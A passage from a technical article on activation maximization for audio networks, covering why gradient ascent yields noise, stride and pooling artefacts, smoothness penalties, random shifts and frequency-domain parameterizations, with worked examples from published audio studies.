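The result depends on whether the budget limits the signal's energy or its peak, and sound files limit the peak. If every sample must lie between $-1$ and 1, the best input is 1 wherever the weight is positive and $-1$ wherever it is negative. A filter shaped like a 200 Hz sine wave then yields a 200 Hz square wave. The response is 27% higher than for a sine wave with the same peak, but the square wave also has partials at 600 Hz, 1,000 Hz and above, which the unit does not respond to. A listener would hear a buzz and might wrongly conclude that the unit detects buzzing.

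Some of the starting noise can also remain. Without rescaling, $n$ steps turn $x_0$ into $x_0+n\eta w$, which adds the filter without removing any of the noise. If the added filter has ten times the noise's amplitude, the noise is 20 dB below it.

In *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2017) studied the filters of a network that assigns tags to music. The network takes 59,049 samples, about 2.7 seconds at 22,050 Hz, and its filters are only three samples long. They started from 729 samples of random noise, or 33 milliseconds, and repeatedly added the normalized gradient. The resulting waveforms were still noisy, but their spectra were useful for sorting the filters by peak frequency. The peaks are evenly spaced at low frequencies and further apart at high ones, and this pattern is more pronounced in higher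 layers. The spacing is roughly that of the mel scale, which was not built into the network.

Sorting any set of sounds by peak frequency would produce a diagonal, even if the sounds were bursts of white noise. But the peaks of white noise would be spread evenly across all frequencies and form a straight line, so the bend in the diagonal is the evidence. Training may not be the only cause of that bend, because each pooling layer also cuts the time resolution by a factor of three. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much the architecture contributes.

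A second paper, *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2017), compared networks for music, spoken commands, and traffic and warning sounds. It again used 729 samples because six layers that each shorten the signal by a factor of three reduce that length to a single time step. All three networks had the same kind of frequency spacing, but the music network had more low-frequency filters than the speech network, and the filters for traffic and warning sounds were simpler and more concentrated at low frequencies. These differences must come from training, since the architecture was nearly the same.

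Both papers use each optimized sound to place a filter on a frequency scale, which requires only a peak frequency. A waveform can be mostly noise and still have a clear spectral peak, but that peak would not be enough to tell a bark from a cough.

Spectrogram networks have also given readable patterns in early layers. In *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Polyphonic Sound Event Detection*, Çakır, Parascandolo and colleagues (2017) trained networks to detect overlapping events such as gunshots and crying babies. Starting from Gaussian noise, they made 100 gradient updates to the input for each of several neurons in three convolutional layers. The images they chose to show contain distinct patterns that grow more complex with depth. They note that the search works only if it does not get stuck in a weak local maximum. Because the filters are five frames wide and there is no pooling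 over time, a neuron in even the third layer depends on at most 13 frames of sound.

### How small changes add up

A linear unit adds up the effects of all its inputs, so many tiny changes can have a large effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, express this in a formula. If $n$ input values each change by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the response, and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the response rises by

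$$\Delta a=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

One second of sound at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples. With an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per sample, the response rises by $0.01\times0.01\times16{,}000=1.6$. Each change is 1% of the largest value a sample can take, or 40 dB below full scale. If the unit is a logit with a sigmoid output, this rise multiplies the odds of the class by about five.

The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If every sample moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the response would typically change by about 0.013, less than a hundredth as much.

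Gradient ascent can produce noise because the best input to a linear unit is its filter, and a filter can work well on real recordings while consisting mostly of noise. Suppose a "dog bark" filter is the sum of a bark-like pattern $b$ and a noise-like pattern $r$ at right angles to it, and $b$ has only 1% of the filter's energy. Real recordings contain barks but almost nothing that lines up with $r$, so the response to them depends almost entirely on $b$. The best input has the same proportions as the filter, so noise makes up 99% of its energy and the bark is 20 dB below the noise. This input produces ten times the response of a pure bark with the same energy.

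Training does little to remove $r$. When a linear classifier learns by gradient descent, every update to its weights is a combination of training recordings. Any part of the random initial weights that is orthogonal to all those recordings stays unchanged, unless a weight penalty shrinks it.

A classifier can work well even when its weights look meaningless to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s and measured an error rate of 1.6% on normal images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99%. The shifts followed the signs of the classifier's weights, yet a person looking at the pattern would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s.

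A deep network with ReLUs is piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the linear pieces along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and finds many, more than along lines in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that both images lie in one linear region, so the formula $\varepsilon mn$ is a poor estimate for a large change to a deep network's input. But gradient ascent does not need a single linear region, because it recomputes the gradient at every step. To a first approximation, step $n$ raises the response by $\eta\,\|\nabla a(x_n)\|^2$, which is again a sum over all the samples, so small contributions can still add up along a path that crosses many pieces.

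### Patterns from strides and pooling

Some of the noise has a regular pattern caused by the layout of the layers. A strided convolution moves its filter several positions at a time, so some inputs may enter more windows than others. For example, a filter three samples long that moves two samples at a time covers samples 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Apart from the ends, odd-numbered samples enter two windows and even-numbered samples enter only one. If all the weights are 1 and the target is the sum of the outputs, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1 regardless of the sound. At 16,000 samples per second, this alternation adds an 8,000 Hz tone to the input at every step.

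In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain that this uneven overlap occurs when the filter's length is not a multiple of its stride. They describe it mainly in networks that generate images, but backpropagation through a convolutional layer performs the same operation, so the pattern also appears in gradients. They single out audio as a field where such high-frequency artefacts would be especially harmful.

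The gradient can still have a regular grid pattern when the filter's length is a multiple of the stride. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2-by-2-pixel filter that moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel falls in exactly one window. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is $-1$. The gradient of the summed output is therefore $-1$ at one pixel in each 2-by-2 block and 1 at the other three.

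In speech encoders, the grid can be coarse enough to hear as a buzz. Neighbouring windows in wav2vec 2.0 overlap by 80 samples, so 80 of every 320 samples contribute to two vectors and the other 240 to only one. If the target is a channel's average over the clip, the gradient's strength may rise and fall 50 times per second. A listener could mistake the resulting buzz for something the channel has learned to detect.

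Max pooling adds a less regular pattern. It keeps the largest value in each group, so only that value receives a gradient. If a group contains 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the gradient reaches only the 0.9. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly over the group. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compares the two in an image classifier, ResNet50, and finds more high-frequency power in the gradients with max pooling.

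For a linear network, a better search would not remove the grid, because the gradient is the network's overall filter and any periodic pattern in it is part of the best possible input. *Feature Visualization* describes strides and pooling as an important part of the cause of high-frequency noise, but says that the reason it forms is not fully understood.

### A network that predicts letters

The clearest audio evidence that results get worse with depth comes from speech recognition. In *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, Krug and Stober (2018) trained a convolutional network to predict letters from spectrograms of read English. Each prediction depends on 206 time steps and 128 mel bands, so gradient ascent had 26,368 input values to adjust.

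They picked a random excerpt in which the network predicted the letter "a" and chose the neurons that responded most strongly to it in several layers. At the output, this was the neuron for "a". Starting from small random input values, they ran 250 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each input value, with a learning rate of 0.05. They also subtracted an L1 penalty on the absolute values of the input and an L2 penalty on their squares, each with a weight of 0.001.

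In the first two layers, the results showed recognizable spectrogram features. The neuron in layer 1 responded to energy shifting towards higher frequencies, and the one in layer 2 combined several changes in energy, mainly at low frequencies. In layer 8 and at the output, the results no longer looked like spectrograms, and Krug and Stober could not identify any feature in them. They judged the results by eye and left converting them to sound for future work.

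The penalties could not have prevented this. Like a Gaussian prior, they do not depend on how the values are arranged, so a vowel's spectrogram and a random shuffle of its values receive the same penalties.

The optimized input for the output neuron was unreadable, but it was zero at the beginning and end, which Krug and Stober took as a sign that the network does not use its full capacity. The L1 penalty pulls a value to zero when changing it would affect the response too little to outweigh the penalty, so the zeros can show which time steps have little effect on the neuron.

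A similar failure occurred with environmental sounds when the search started from a recording. *Listen to Interpret* (2022) tests an existing method, FLINT, which uses activation maximization to show what its learned attributes represent. The test clips included a rooster and a sheep with added white noise, and each search started from a weakened copy of the clip's log-mel spectrogram. The results typically kept the noise, and nothing in them was recognizable by ear. Because the noise was already in the starting clips, this experiment shows only that the search failed to remove it.

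### Starting noise and speaker recognition

A speaker-recognition experiment shows how strongly a network can respond to unreadable inputs, which Krug and Stober's experiment does not. In *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition*, Pizzi, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) used a network that takes 200 milliseconds of sound (3,200 samples) and assigns a probability to each of 462 speakers. For each speaker, they minimized $1-p$, where $p$ is that speaker's probability. This is activation maximization under another name, with a class probability as the target.

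The experiment used many starting sounds and measured how often the network identified the optimized sound as the intended speaker. Another version used overlapping windows. After optimizing one window, it moved forward 500 samples and optimized again, so each new search began with 2,700 optimized samples and 500 unoptimized ones.

| Starting sound | Separate windows | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
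| All ones | 0.43% | 5.41% |
| All zeros | 0.65% | 8.87% |
| Brown noise (mostly low frequencies) | 5.84% | 31.82% |
| Recorded speech from another collection | 6.28% | 22.73% |
| The same speech mixed with noise | 52.60% | 90.26% |
| White noise | 54.11% | 88.31% |
| Random samples, Laplace distribution | 54.33% | 90.48% |
| Random samples, Gumbel distribution | 54.76% | 89.83% |

The results depended heavily on the starting input. With separate windows, starting from Gumbel noise led to the right speaker in 253 of 462 cases, while starting from all zeros did so in three. The group suspects that gradient steps have difficulty turning a constant into anything like a speech wave. The shape of the random distribution hardly mattered.

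The poor results from starting with recorded speech are more surprising, as is how much mixing in 15% noise helped. One possible reason is that the network confidently assigns the recording to the wrong speaker, so the target speaker's probability is near zero and its gradient vanishes. Adding noise may reduce that confidence. Alternatively, the noise may supply high frequencies that the search can then shape. Repeating the experiment with logits would help separate the two explanations.

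Overlapping windows raised the best result from 54.76% to 90.48%. Pizzi and colleagues attribute the gain to starting each new search from a partly optimized input. But most samples also go through six or seven searches instead of one, so the additional optimization may account for some of the gain.

Despite the higher success rate, the optimized sounds do not necessarily sound like speech and would not fool a human listener, according to Pizzi and colleagues. The group also compared the sounds by their d-vectors, the internal vectors that the network uses to represent voices. A speaker's real recordings lie about 0.19 apart on average. With the Gumbel start, optimized sounds that the network assigned to the right speaker lay about 0.80 from that speaker's recordings when the windows were separate and 0.75 when they overlapped. Brown noise led to smaller distances, about 0.68, but to far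 fewer correct identifications, so a higher success rate did not mean that the sounds were closer to real speech, even by the network's own measure.

### Testing the explanations

The best explanation for these results is that the search leaves the region covered by the training data. Training shapes a network's responses to recordings but does little to control its responses to other arrays of numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by feeding 10,000 arrays of Gaussian noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Another type of network, whose response fades with distance from learned reference points, never gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

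A search that starts from noise may therefore need very few steps to reach a high response. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a network trained on small colour photographs in ten classes. After they added a single gradient step towards a chosen class to noise, the network classified the result as that class 75.3% of the time on average, though only 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest class. Once the response is high, the objective does not reward replacing the noise with a recognizable object.

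In a second, cleaner test, Pizzi and colleagues optimized the d-vector directly instead of a sound, so the input passed through only the final classification layer. The network classified every optimized vector as the intended speaker. But even from the best starting point, the vectors were 0.84 from those of real recordings, more than four times the usual distance between recordings of one speaker. This part of the network has no strided layers, and the search succeeded every time, so neither grid patterns nor a failed search can explain the distance.

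Krug and Stober argue instead that neurons in higher layers respond to many different patterns, so no single input can represent them all naturally. The letter "a" stands for different sounds in "cat", "father" and "late", and they conclude that the network has no single abstract representation of the letter.

Having several preferred patterns does not by itself produce noise, however. Consider a unit that responds to a 200 Hz tone whatever its phase:

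$$a(x)=(s\cdot x)^2+(c\cdot x)^2$$

Here $s$ and $c$ are orthogonal sine and cosine waves at 200 Hz with equal energy. Changing the phase of a 200 Hz tone doesn't change this unit's activation. Gradient ascent amplifies whichever phase is strongest in the starting noise and returns a clean tone. When a target averages many such units over a clip, each stretch of sound may settle on a different phase, and the jumps between stretches add clicks that aren't needed to activate any unit.

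Image experiments support the same conclusion. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Optimizing several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, showed that the unit responds mainly to fur. Such a unit has several preferred patterns, but each is recognizable under suitable constraints.

Krug and Stober's data also suggest that variety does not fully explain the problem. They took real excerpts that the network had labelled "a", aligned them, averaged them and subtracted the average for all letters. Two formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract, stood out near 700 and 2,700 Hz. Real examples of "a" therefore share a pattern that did not appear in the optimized input. This is not decisive, because the network may rely on something other than what the excerpts share. Optimizing units for single speech sounds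 instead of letters would be a fairer test. If the results were still unreadable, varied pronunciation could not be the main cause.

Poor optimization is the easiest explanation to check. An experimenter can compare the response to the optimized input with the highest response to any real recording. If the optimized input scores far lower, the search has probably stopped at a poor local maximum, and a new start or more steps may help. If it scores higher, the search has already met its objective.

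There is good reason to expect some local maxima. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) includes a theorem that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies. Frequency here means how rapidly the response changes as the input changes, not pitch. Suppose that changing one input value by $u$ gives the response $\sin u+0.01\sin 1000u$. The ripple is a hundredth as high as the main wave, but its slope reaches 10, while the main wave's slope never exceeds 1. Gradient ascent with small steps would stop at the top of the nearest ripple.

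Pizzi and colleagues' results show that optimization matters, since changing only the starting point raised the success rate from under 1% to over 50%. Improving the search with overlapping windows raised identification to about 90%, but the sounds were still not reliably speech-like. *Feature Visualization* reports something similar for images. Carefully tuning the learning rate did not remove the noise. Longer runs brought out some of what the neuron detects, but high-frequency patterns still dominated. A filter made of 1% bark and 99% noise would behave the same way.

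## Smoothness penalties, random shifts and frequency-domain inputs

In the noise from an unconstrained search, neighbouring values jump up and down, the pattern often depends on exactly where the network's strides fall, and high frequencies carry more energy than in real recordings. Researchers can describe these differences without training another network, and they write priors by hand to target them. Most of these priors were developed for images, and several behave quite differently on sound.

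### Penalties on a spectrogram

Let $M(\tau,k)$ be the magnitude in frame $\tau$ at frequency $k$, so that silence is zero. The L1 and L2 penalties measure how much sound there is:

$$L_1=\sum_{\tau,k}|M(\tau,k)|\qquad L_2=\sum_{\tau,k}M(\tau,k)^2$$

Total variation measures how much neighbouring values differ. A spectrogram has two kinds of neighbour, so it needs two formulas:

$$TV_{\text{time}}=\sum_{\tau,k}|M(\tau+1,k)-M(\tau,k)|$$

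$$TV_{\text{freq}}=\sum_{\tau,k}|M(\tau,k+1)-M(\tau,k)|$$

Each penalty has its own weight in the objective. L1 pulls every value towards zero with equal strength, whereas L2 pulls in proportion to the value and so mainly shrinks the largest ones. Both push the input towards silence only if zero represents silence, which is false for many networks. Krug and Stober (2020) point out in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* that a zero in a spectrogram rescaled to an average of zero does not mean that the frequency is absent.

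*Feature Visualization* traces the total-variation penalty to work by Mahendran and Vedaldi in 2015 on reconstructing images, and *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) still adds it to activation maximization. The penalty suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. It suits sound less well, because a steady tone varies much more along frequency than along time. If each partial of the test tone, at 200, 400 and 600 Hz, fills exactly one frequency bin with height 1, the steps up and down along frequency add 2 to the penalty per partial, or 6 per frame. Along time, the tone adds 3 when it begins and 3 when it ends. Over one second, or 100 frames, the total is 600 along frequency and 6 along time.

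Filling in the gaps, so that all 11 bins from 200 to 600 Hz have height 1, lowers the frequency penalty from 6 per frame to 2, although the array now describes a solid band of sound instead of a note. A click, with all 201 bins at height 1 in a single frame, has a penalty of 0 along frequency and 402 along time. If both axes have the same weight, as they normally would in an image, the note and the click each have a penalty of about 2 per unit of magnitude, compared with about 0.2 for the solid band. A smoothness penalty borrowed from images therefore favours blurred sounds over both notes and clicks.

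L1 favors the three partials instead, since its penalty is 3 per frame for them and 11 for the solid band. An experimenter can also penalize only changes over time, which suppresses clicks but spares harmonics, or only changes along frequency, which does the reverse. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to guessing, before the search begins, what kind of sound the unit detects.

*Feature Visualization* notes that smoothness penalties on images also discourage genuine detail such as edges. The loss is worse in a spectrogram, because a partial is little more than two edges side by side. *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features* (Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro, 2019) concludes that image techniques carry over to spectrograms only to a limited extent, because the two axes represent different things. One alternative in *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing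 with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) is to treat each frequency as a separate channel, so that a penalty on differences between spatial neighbours no longer applies across frequencies.

The same difficulty arises with brain recordings. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) combines total variation, L1 and jitter to find inputs for a network that processes electrical signals from the scalp. The input's axes are time and a list of electrodes, so smoothness along the electrode axis depends on the order of the list.

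A total variation penalty on a waveform increases with pitch. A sine wave of amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$ moves through a distance of $4A$ in each cycle, so its total variation is $4Af$ per second, or $800A$ at 200 Hz and $16{,}000A$ at 4,000 Hz. A whistle at the higher frequency therefore receives 20 times the penalty of a hum at the lower frequency with the same amplitude, even though it sounds just as smooth.

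### Audio DeepDream

An early attempt to penalize roughness in sound put the penalties inside the network instead of on its input. In *Audio Deepdream*, Ardila, Resnick and colleagues (2016) wanted to do for music what DeepDream had done for photographs, and began by training a network on raw audio.

A factorization algorithm used listening histories to give every music track a vector of 100 numbers that captured patterns in who listened to what. The network had six convolutional layers and learned to predict a track's vector, scaled to length 1, from 30 seconds of its audio at 16,000 samples per second. Its predictions explained 23% of the variance on held-out tracks. The researchers hoped that such a broad task would teach the network about music in general, much as classifying photographs had taught image networks about objects.

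Its first layer had 192 filters, each 50 milliseconds long, which moved in steps of 10 milliseconds. After training, most of them responded to particular frequencies, spaced roughly logarithmically, so the layer's output resembled a learned spectrogram. Write $h_{t,c}$ for the output of filter $c$ at step $t$. The group tried two additional terms:

$$\text{sparsity}=\sum_{t,c}|h_{t,c}|\qquad \text{continuity}=\sum_{t,c}\bigl(h_{t+1,c}-h_{t,c}\bigr)^2$$

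The sparsity term is an L1 penalty on the filter outputs. The continuity term discourages sudden changes over time and ignores differences between filters, so it does not penalize a sound for having separate partials.

The continuity penalty can penalize even steady tones, because a filter's output depends on phase. A 200 Hz tone completes exactly two cycles in a 10-millisecond step, so each filter gives the same output at every step and the penalty is zero. A 250 Hz tone completes two and a half cycles, so the output changes sign at every step and the penalty is the highest possible for a tone of that strength. Pooling over neighbouring steps would hide some of this effect, but applying the penalty to magnitudes would avoid it altogether.

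Ardila and colleagues started their searches from noise or silence and maximized targets such as the mean output of the last layer. At each step they divided the gradient by its largest value before applying the learning rate. They reported that the result was not musical, but not purely noise either. They attributed this to the first layer, whose filters still contained a lot of noise after training, and they expected any sound generated through those filters to contain noise too. This fits the linear case, where the best input to a filter is the filter itself, including its noise. A continuity penalty reduces change over time in the filter outputs, but it cannot remove noise from the filters.

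### A network for vocal imitations

A network that matches recordings to vocal imitations of them yielded better-sounding descriptions. Zhang, Pardo and Duan (2018) built the network in *Siamese Style Convolutional Neural Networks for Sound Search by Vocal Imitation* so that people could find a sound effect by imitating it. One convolutional tower processes the imitation, another processes a candidate recording, and fully connected layers estimate how well the two match.

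For each tower, the group chose four neurons at random in each of three convolutional layers and ran gradient ascent on the input spectrogram from a random start. They replaced the network's ReLUs with leaky ReLUs of slope 0.3 to prevent zero gradients, and used the Griffin-Lim algorithm to turn the optimized spectrograms into sound. They describe no smoothness penalty or random shifts.

In the imitation tower, the optimized spectrograms showed edges in the first layer, textures in the second and spectrogram-like patterns in the third. Zhang and colleagues heard low humming from the first layer, more spectral components from the second, and delicate bird chirping and flowing water from the third. The recording tower produced constant pitches and spikes, then fast changes, then what they call modulated sound effects.

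The fully connected layers take both inputs, so the search produced a pair of sounds for each neuron. The two sounds changed over time in similar ways but had different timbres. The sound for the imitation input was more natural, like an animal, and the sound for the recording input was like a robot voice. This is plausible for a network that matches a person's imitation to the original, because a voice can follow an engine's timing more easily than its timbre.

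These descriptions are the group's own, and some of them could equally describe defects. In a different experiment, Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues used plain Gaussian noise and thought it sounded like flowing water (*Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification*, 2022). A watery sound from the third layer may therefore be partly leftover noise. Griffin-Lim's metallic quality could explain the robot voice, although the more natural half of each pair went through the same algorithm.

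The experiment included one comparison, between inputs optimized for a network trained from scratch and inputs optimized for a version whose towers were first trained to recognize spoken languages and city sounds. The pre-trained version gave sharper, more detailed patterns in the imitation tower and was also better at finding the right recording. Because the search procedure was the same for both, the added detail presumably came from the network. The comparison did not test how a penalty or jitter would have changed the sounds.

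### What random shifts do

Jitter randomly shifts the input during optimization, which discourages noise that excites a unit only when every sample lines up with the network's filters. Such noise fails if the sound moves slightly, while a recording of a dog still sounds like a dog after a delay of one millisecond. *Feature Visualization* credits the idea to the 2015 blog post on *Inceptionism*. For its own images, it applies a shift of up to 16 pixels, then small random changes of scale and angle, then a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

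At each step the experimenter delays the input by a random amount $\delta$ and follows the gradient of the response to the delayed sound. Over many steps, this maximizes the average response over all the possible shifts:

$$a_J(x)=\frac{1}{2T}\int_{-T}^{T}a(S_\delta x)\,d\delta$$

$S_\delta x$ is the sound $x$ delayed by $\delta$, and the shifts are uniform between $-T$ and $T$. For a linear unit, shifting the sound one way is the same as shifting the filter the other way. The average response is therefore the response of a single blurred filter, the average of all the shifted copies of $w$. If $w$ contains a wave of frequency $f$ and starting phase $\varphi$, the blurred filter contains

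$$\frac{1}{2T}\int_{-T}^{T}\cos\bigl(2\pi f(t+\delta)+\varphi\bigr)\,d\delta=\frac{\sin(2\pi fT)}{2\pi fT}\cos(2\pi ft+\varphi)$$

Jitter thus multiplies each frequency in the filter by $\sin(2\pi fT)/(2\pi fT)$. With shifts of up to 1 millisecond either way, the factor is 0.76 at 200 Hz, 0.23 at 400 Hz and $-0.16$ at 600 Hz. Without jitter, a unit whose filter contains all three partials at equal strength would produce a tone with a third of its energy in each. With jitter, 88% of the energy is at 200 Hz, 8% at 400 Hz and 4% at 600 Hz, and the negative factor inverts the 600 Hz wave. A listener might conclude that the unit detects a dull hum when it really detects a brighter note.

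The same factor explains why jitter removes hiss. The factor's magnitude is at most $1/(2\pi fT)$, so at most 4% of each wave above 4,000 Hz remains. Jitter also nearly removes the 8,000 Hz tone that a stride of two adds to the gradient. Shifting this tone by one sample reverses its sign, so averaging over the 33 possible whole-sample shifts from $-16$ to 16 leaves one thirty-third of it.

Random shifts do not weaken the tones that phase-insensitive units respond to. A delay changes only the phase of a steady 200 Hz tone, so the earlier unit $(s\cdot x)^2+(c\cdot x)^2$ responds to it as strongly as before. A unit that adds up such sine and cosine pairs for 200, 400 and 600 Hz would keep all three partials at full strength. Units in networks with a spectrogram input are mostly insensitive to phase, because a delay of 1 millisecond hardly changes the magnitudes in a 25-millisecond window. For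 the same reason, such a small delay does little to remove noise from an optimized spectrogram, so the experimenter has to shift the spectrogram by whole frames.

Wider shifts remove more of the buzz caused by overlapping windows, but they can also remove the tone. In wav2vec 2.0, these windows can make the gradient's strength rise and fall 50 times per second. Shifts of up to 1 millisecond leave 98% of this variation, while shifts of up to 10 milliseconds either way cover the full 20-millisecond period and remove it completely. However, the wider shifts also average a linear unit's response to exactly zero at 200, 400 and 600 Hz, so they are safe only for units that respond to the tone in any phase.

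### Shifts in pitch

Vertical and horizontal shifts are much alike in an image, but shifting a spectrogram up changes the pitch, and the result depends on the frequency scale. Harmonic partials are whole-number multiples of one frequency, such as 200 Hz. On a linear scale, the shift adds the same amount to every partial, say 50 Hz, which destroys that relationship. On a logarithmic scale, it multiplies every partial by the same factor, say 1.25, which preserves it. The mel scale, which most audio networks use, falls between the two.

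| How the partials move | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tone | 200 Hz | 400 Hz | 600 Hz |
| Add 50 Hz | 250 Hz | 450 Hz | 650 Hz |
| Add 61 mels | 250 Hz | 461 Hz | 672 Hz |
| Multiply by 1.25 | 250 Hz | 500 Hz | 750 Hz |

Only the last row is a note with a pitch of 250 Hz. If a unit responds to harmonic sounds, vertical jitter on an ordinary spectrogram tests it on sounds that are no longer harmonic, and the optimization may converge on a sound with no clear pitch. On a logarithmic frequency scale, a shift by a fixed number of bins multiplies every frequency by the same factor, which preserves the harmonic ratios.

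*Immersions* (Herrmann, 2019) lets a performer explore a music network by listening to sounds that activate chosen parts of it. The network learned without labels, from house music or classical piano, by predicting its own encoding of what comes next. Its input is a time-frequency image of four seconds of sound on a logarithmic frequency scale. The image has 24 bins per octave, so moving up one bin raises the pitch by half a semitone, multiplying the frequency by about 1.03. Some of the network's filters are 25 bins tall, just over an octave, to help them detect overtones. According to the project's web page, a convolutional layer with fixed weights computes the image, which allows the gradient to reach the waveform.

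Herrmann applied small shifts in time and pitch, random masks over parts of the picture, noise in the gradient, and denoising of the input. A poster by Herrmann in *Immersions* also lists penalties on noise and on the network's total activity. The stated reason for the main techniques is that small, imperceptible changes can trap the search in local optima, and that making the search harder should lead to more robust and distinct results.

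The effect of the masks depends on the unit. For a linear unit, hiding each value with a fixed probability only scales down the average response, so the best input stays the same. If a unit responds only when several parts of a sound are present, repeating those parts can raise its average response, because one copy may remain when a mask hides another. Masks can therefore introduce repetition that the unit does not require, and a listener may hear it as rhythm.

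Denoising has a more obvious bias, since it can remove the noise-like sounds that a unit detecting applause or rain responds to. *Immersions* includes audio clips from the piano network but does not compare the constraints. It was also an instrument for live performance, and the player could adjust the strengths of the constraints with a MIDI controller and start from silence, noise or a drum loop. This makes it hard to know which constraint produced a given sound, or how much of the sound came from the starting loop.

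### Searching in the frequency domain

Instead of adding a penalty, an experimenter can change the variables that the search adjusts. A Fourier parameterization stores the sound as a list of complex numbers $z(f)$, one for each frequency, and multiplies each by a fixed weight $s(f)$ before converting the list to a waveform:

$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(s(f)\,z(f)\bigr)$$

Every waveform is still possible, but if $s(f)=1/f$, a change in $z$ has less effect at high frequencies, and the gradient with respect to $z$ is also smaller there. In plain gradient ascent the two effects multiply, so for the same waveform gradient, the waveform changes 400 times more slowly at 4,000 Hz than at 200 Hz. Adam evens out the step sizes in $z$, which reduces the difference to a factor of about 20.

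In the blog post *Rough experiments in feature audiation*, Trenaman (2021) applied activation maximization to the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0. The search started from random Fourier values scaled by $1/f$. Each step shifted the sound slightly in time and added Gaussian noise.

The added noise smooths small ripples in the response. In the earlier example, $\sin u+0.01\sin 1000u$, the ripple can trap a search because its slope reaches 10. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 multiplies the ripple by $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.01, and leaves the main wave almost unchanged. The ripple's slope then never exceeds about 0.11, which is too small to stop the search except near the top of the main wave.

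Trenaman optimized sounds for single units and for whole channels in the encoder's transformer. For a single unit, the search raised its response at one moment while discouraging the responses of neighbouring units and encouraging silence elsewhere. The results from early layers sounded faintly like speech, perhaps like phonemes or parts of them. Maximizing a channel's average response over the whole clip gave chaotic sounds with repeating features and an eerie human quality. The averaging alone would probably cause some repetition.

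The prior contains nothing specific to speech. Its $1/f$ weighting favours low frequencies but has no formants or syllables, so the speech-like quality is more likely to come from the encoder than it would be with a speech-trained vocoder. However, the evidence for this quality is one person's description of selected sounds, and that listener knew the network had learned from speech. The post reports that optimizing in the frequency domain gave better results than optimizing the waveform directly, but it does not publish a comparison. Its list of next steps includes dataset examples, a better signal-to-noise ratio and several different results for each target.

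Whether a Fourier parameterization counts as a prior depends partly on when the search stops. *Feature Visualization* calls it preconditioning, which changes the path of the search but not the maxima of the response. The article leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima, because the images kept improving over very long runs.

The bias never disappears with a linear unit, because its activation has no maximum. Plain gradient ascent with a $1/f$ weighting adds the three equal partials of the test filter in the proportions 1, 1/4 and 1/9, however many steps it takes. A weighting that slows high frequencies is a poor match for a unit that detects the hiss of an "s". Dividing by the typical spectrum of the sounds under study would at least make the assumption explicit.

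### Growing the sound during the search

Image researchers often optimize a small picture first, then enlarge it and continue, so that coarse shapes form before the optimization can add fine noise. Afonja and colleagues used this method to see what the filters had learned in a network that identifies 1,251 speakers from about one second of raw audio. Their paper is mainly about copying such a network by collecting its outputs.

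They began with uniform random noise and maximized a filter's mean activation over five rounds of 100 steps, each on an input 1.8 times as long as the last. The inputs ranged from $1.8^{-2}$ to $1.8^2$ times the network's normal length, or 0.31, 0.56, 1, 1.8 and 3.24 seconds for a one-second network. After each step they clipped every sample to between $-1$ and 1, which they describe as essential to keep the search from diverging.

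Enlarging a sound causes more trouble than enlarging a picture because it changes the pitch. If the procedure stretches the waveform by a factor of 1.8 and plays it at the same rate, every frequency falls by the same factor, or about ten semitones. A 900 Hz tone that excites a filter in one round becomes a 500 Hz tone in the next. The ratios between harmonics stay the same, but the pitch has to be optimized again.

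Four such stretches divide the original frequencies by about 10.5, so at 16,000 samples per second, anything left from the first round ends up below 762 Hz. Afonja and colleagues noticed very low frequencies in some of their results and removed them before comparing filters, because these frequencies made unrelated filters look alike. The stretching could be one cause, but the group did not test this.

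The optimized sounds showed simple patterns in the first layer, such as a single frequency band, and broader, more complex ones in the fourth. As a check that did not depend on the search, the group also played sine waves of many frequencies to one first-layer filter and recorded its activation. The response had a main peak and small spikes at harmonically related frequencies. Pure tones contain no optimizer artefacts, so this result supports the idea that the filter is selective for frequency. The same check would be less informative for a fourth-layer filter that responds only to a combination of frequencies or a change over time.

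### Fixing the magnitudes

The strongest constraint of this family comes from vision. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that a Fourier parameterization no longer kept high frequencies under control in recent image networks. They fixed the magnitude of every frequency at its average over a collection of natural images and let the search change only the phases:

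$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\Bigl[a\bigl(g(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr]\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\bigl[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\bigr]$$

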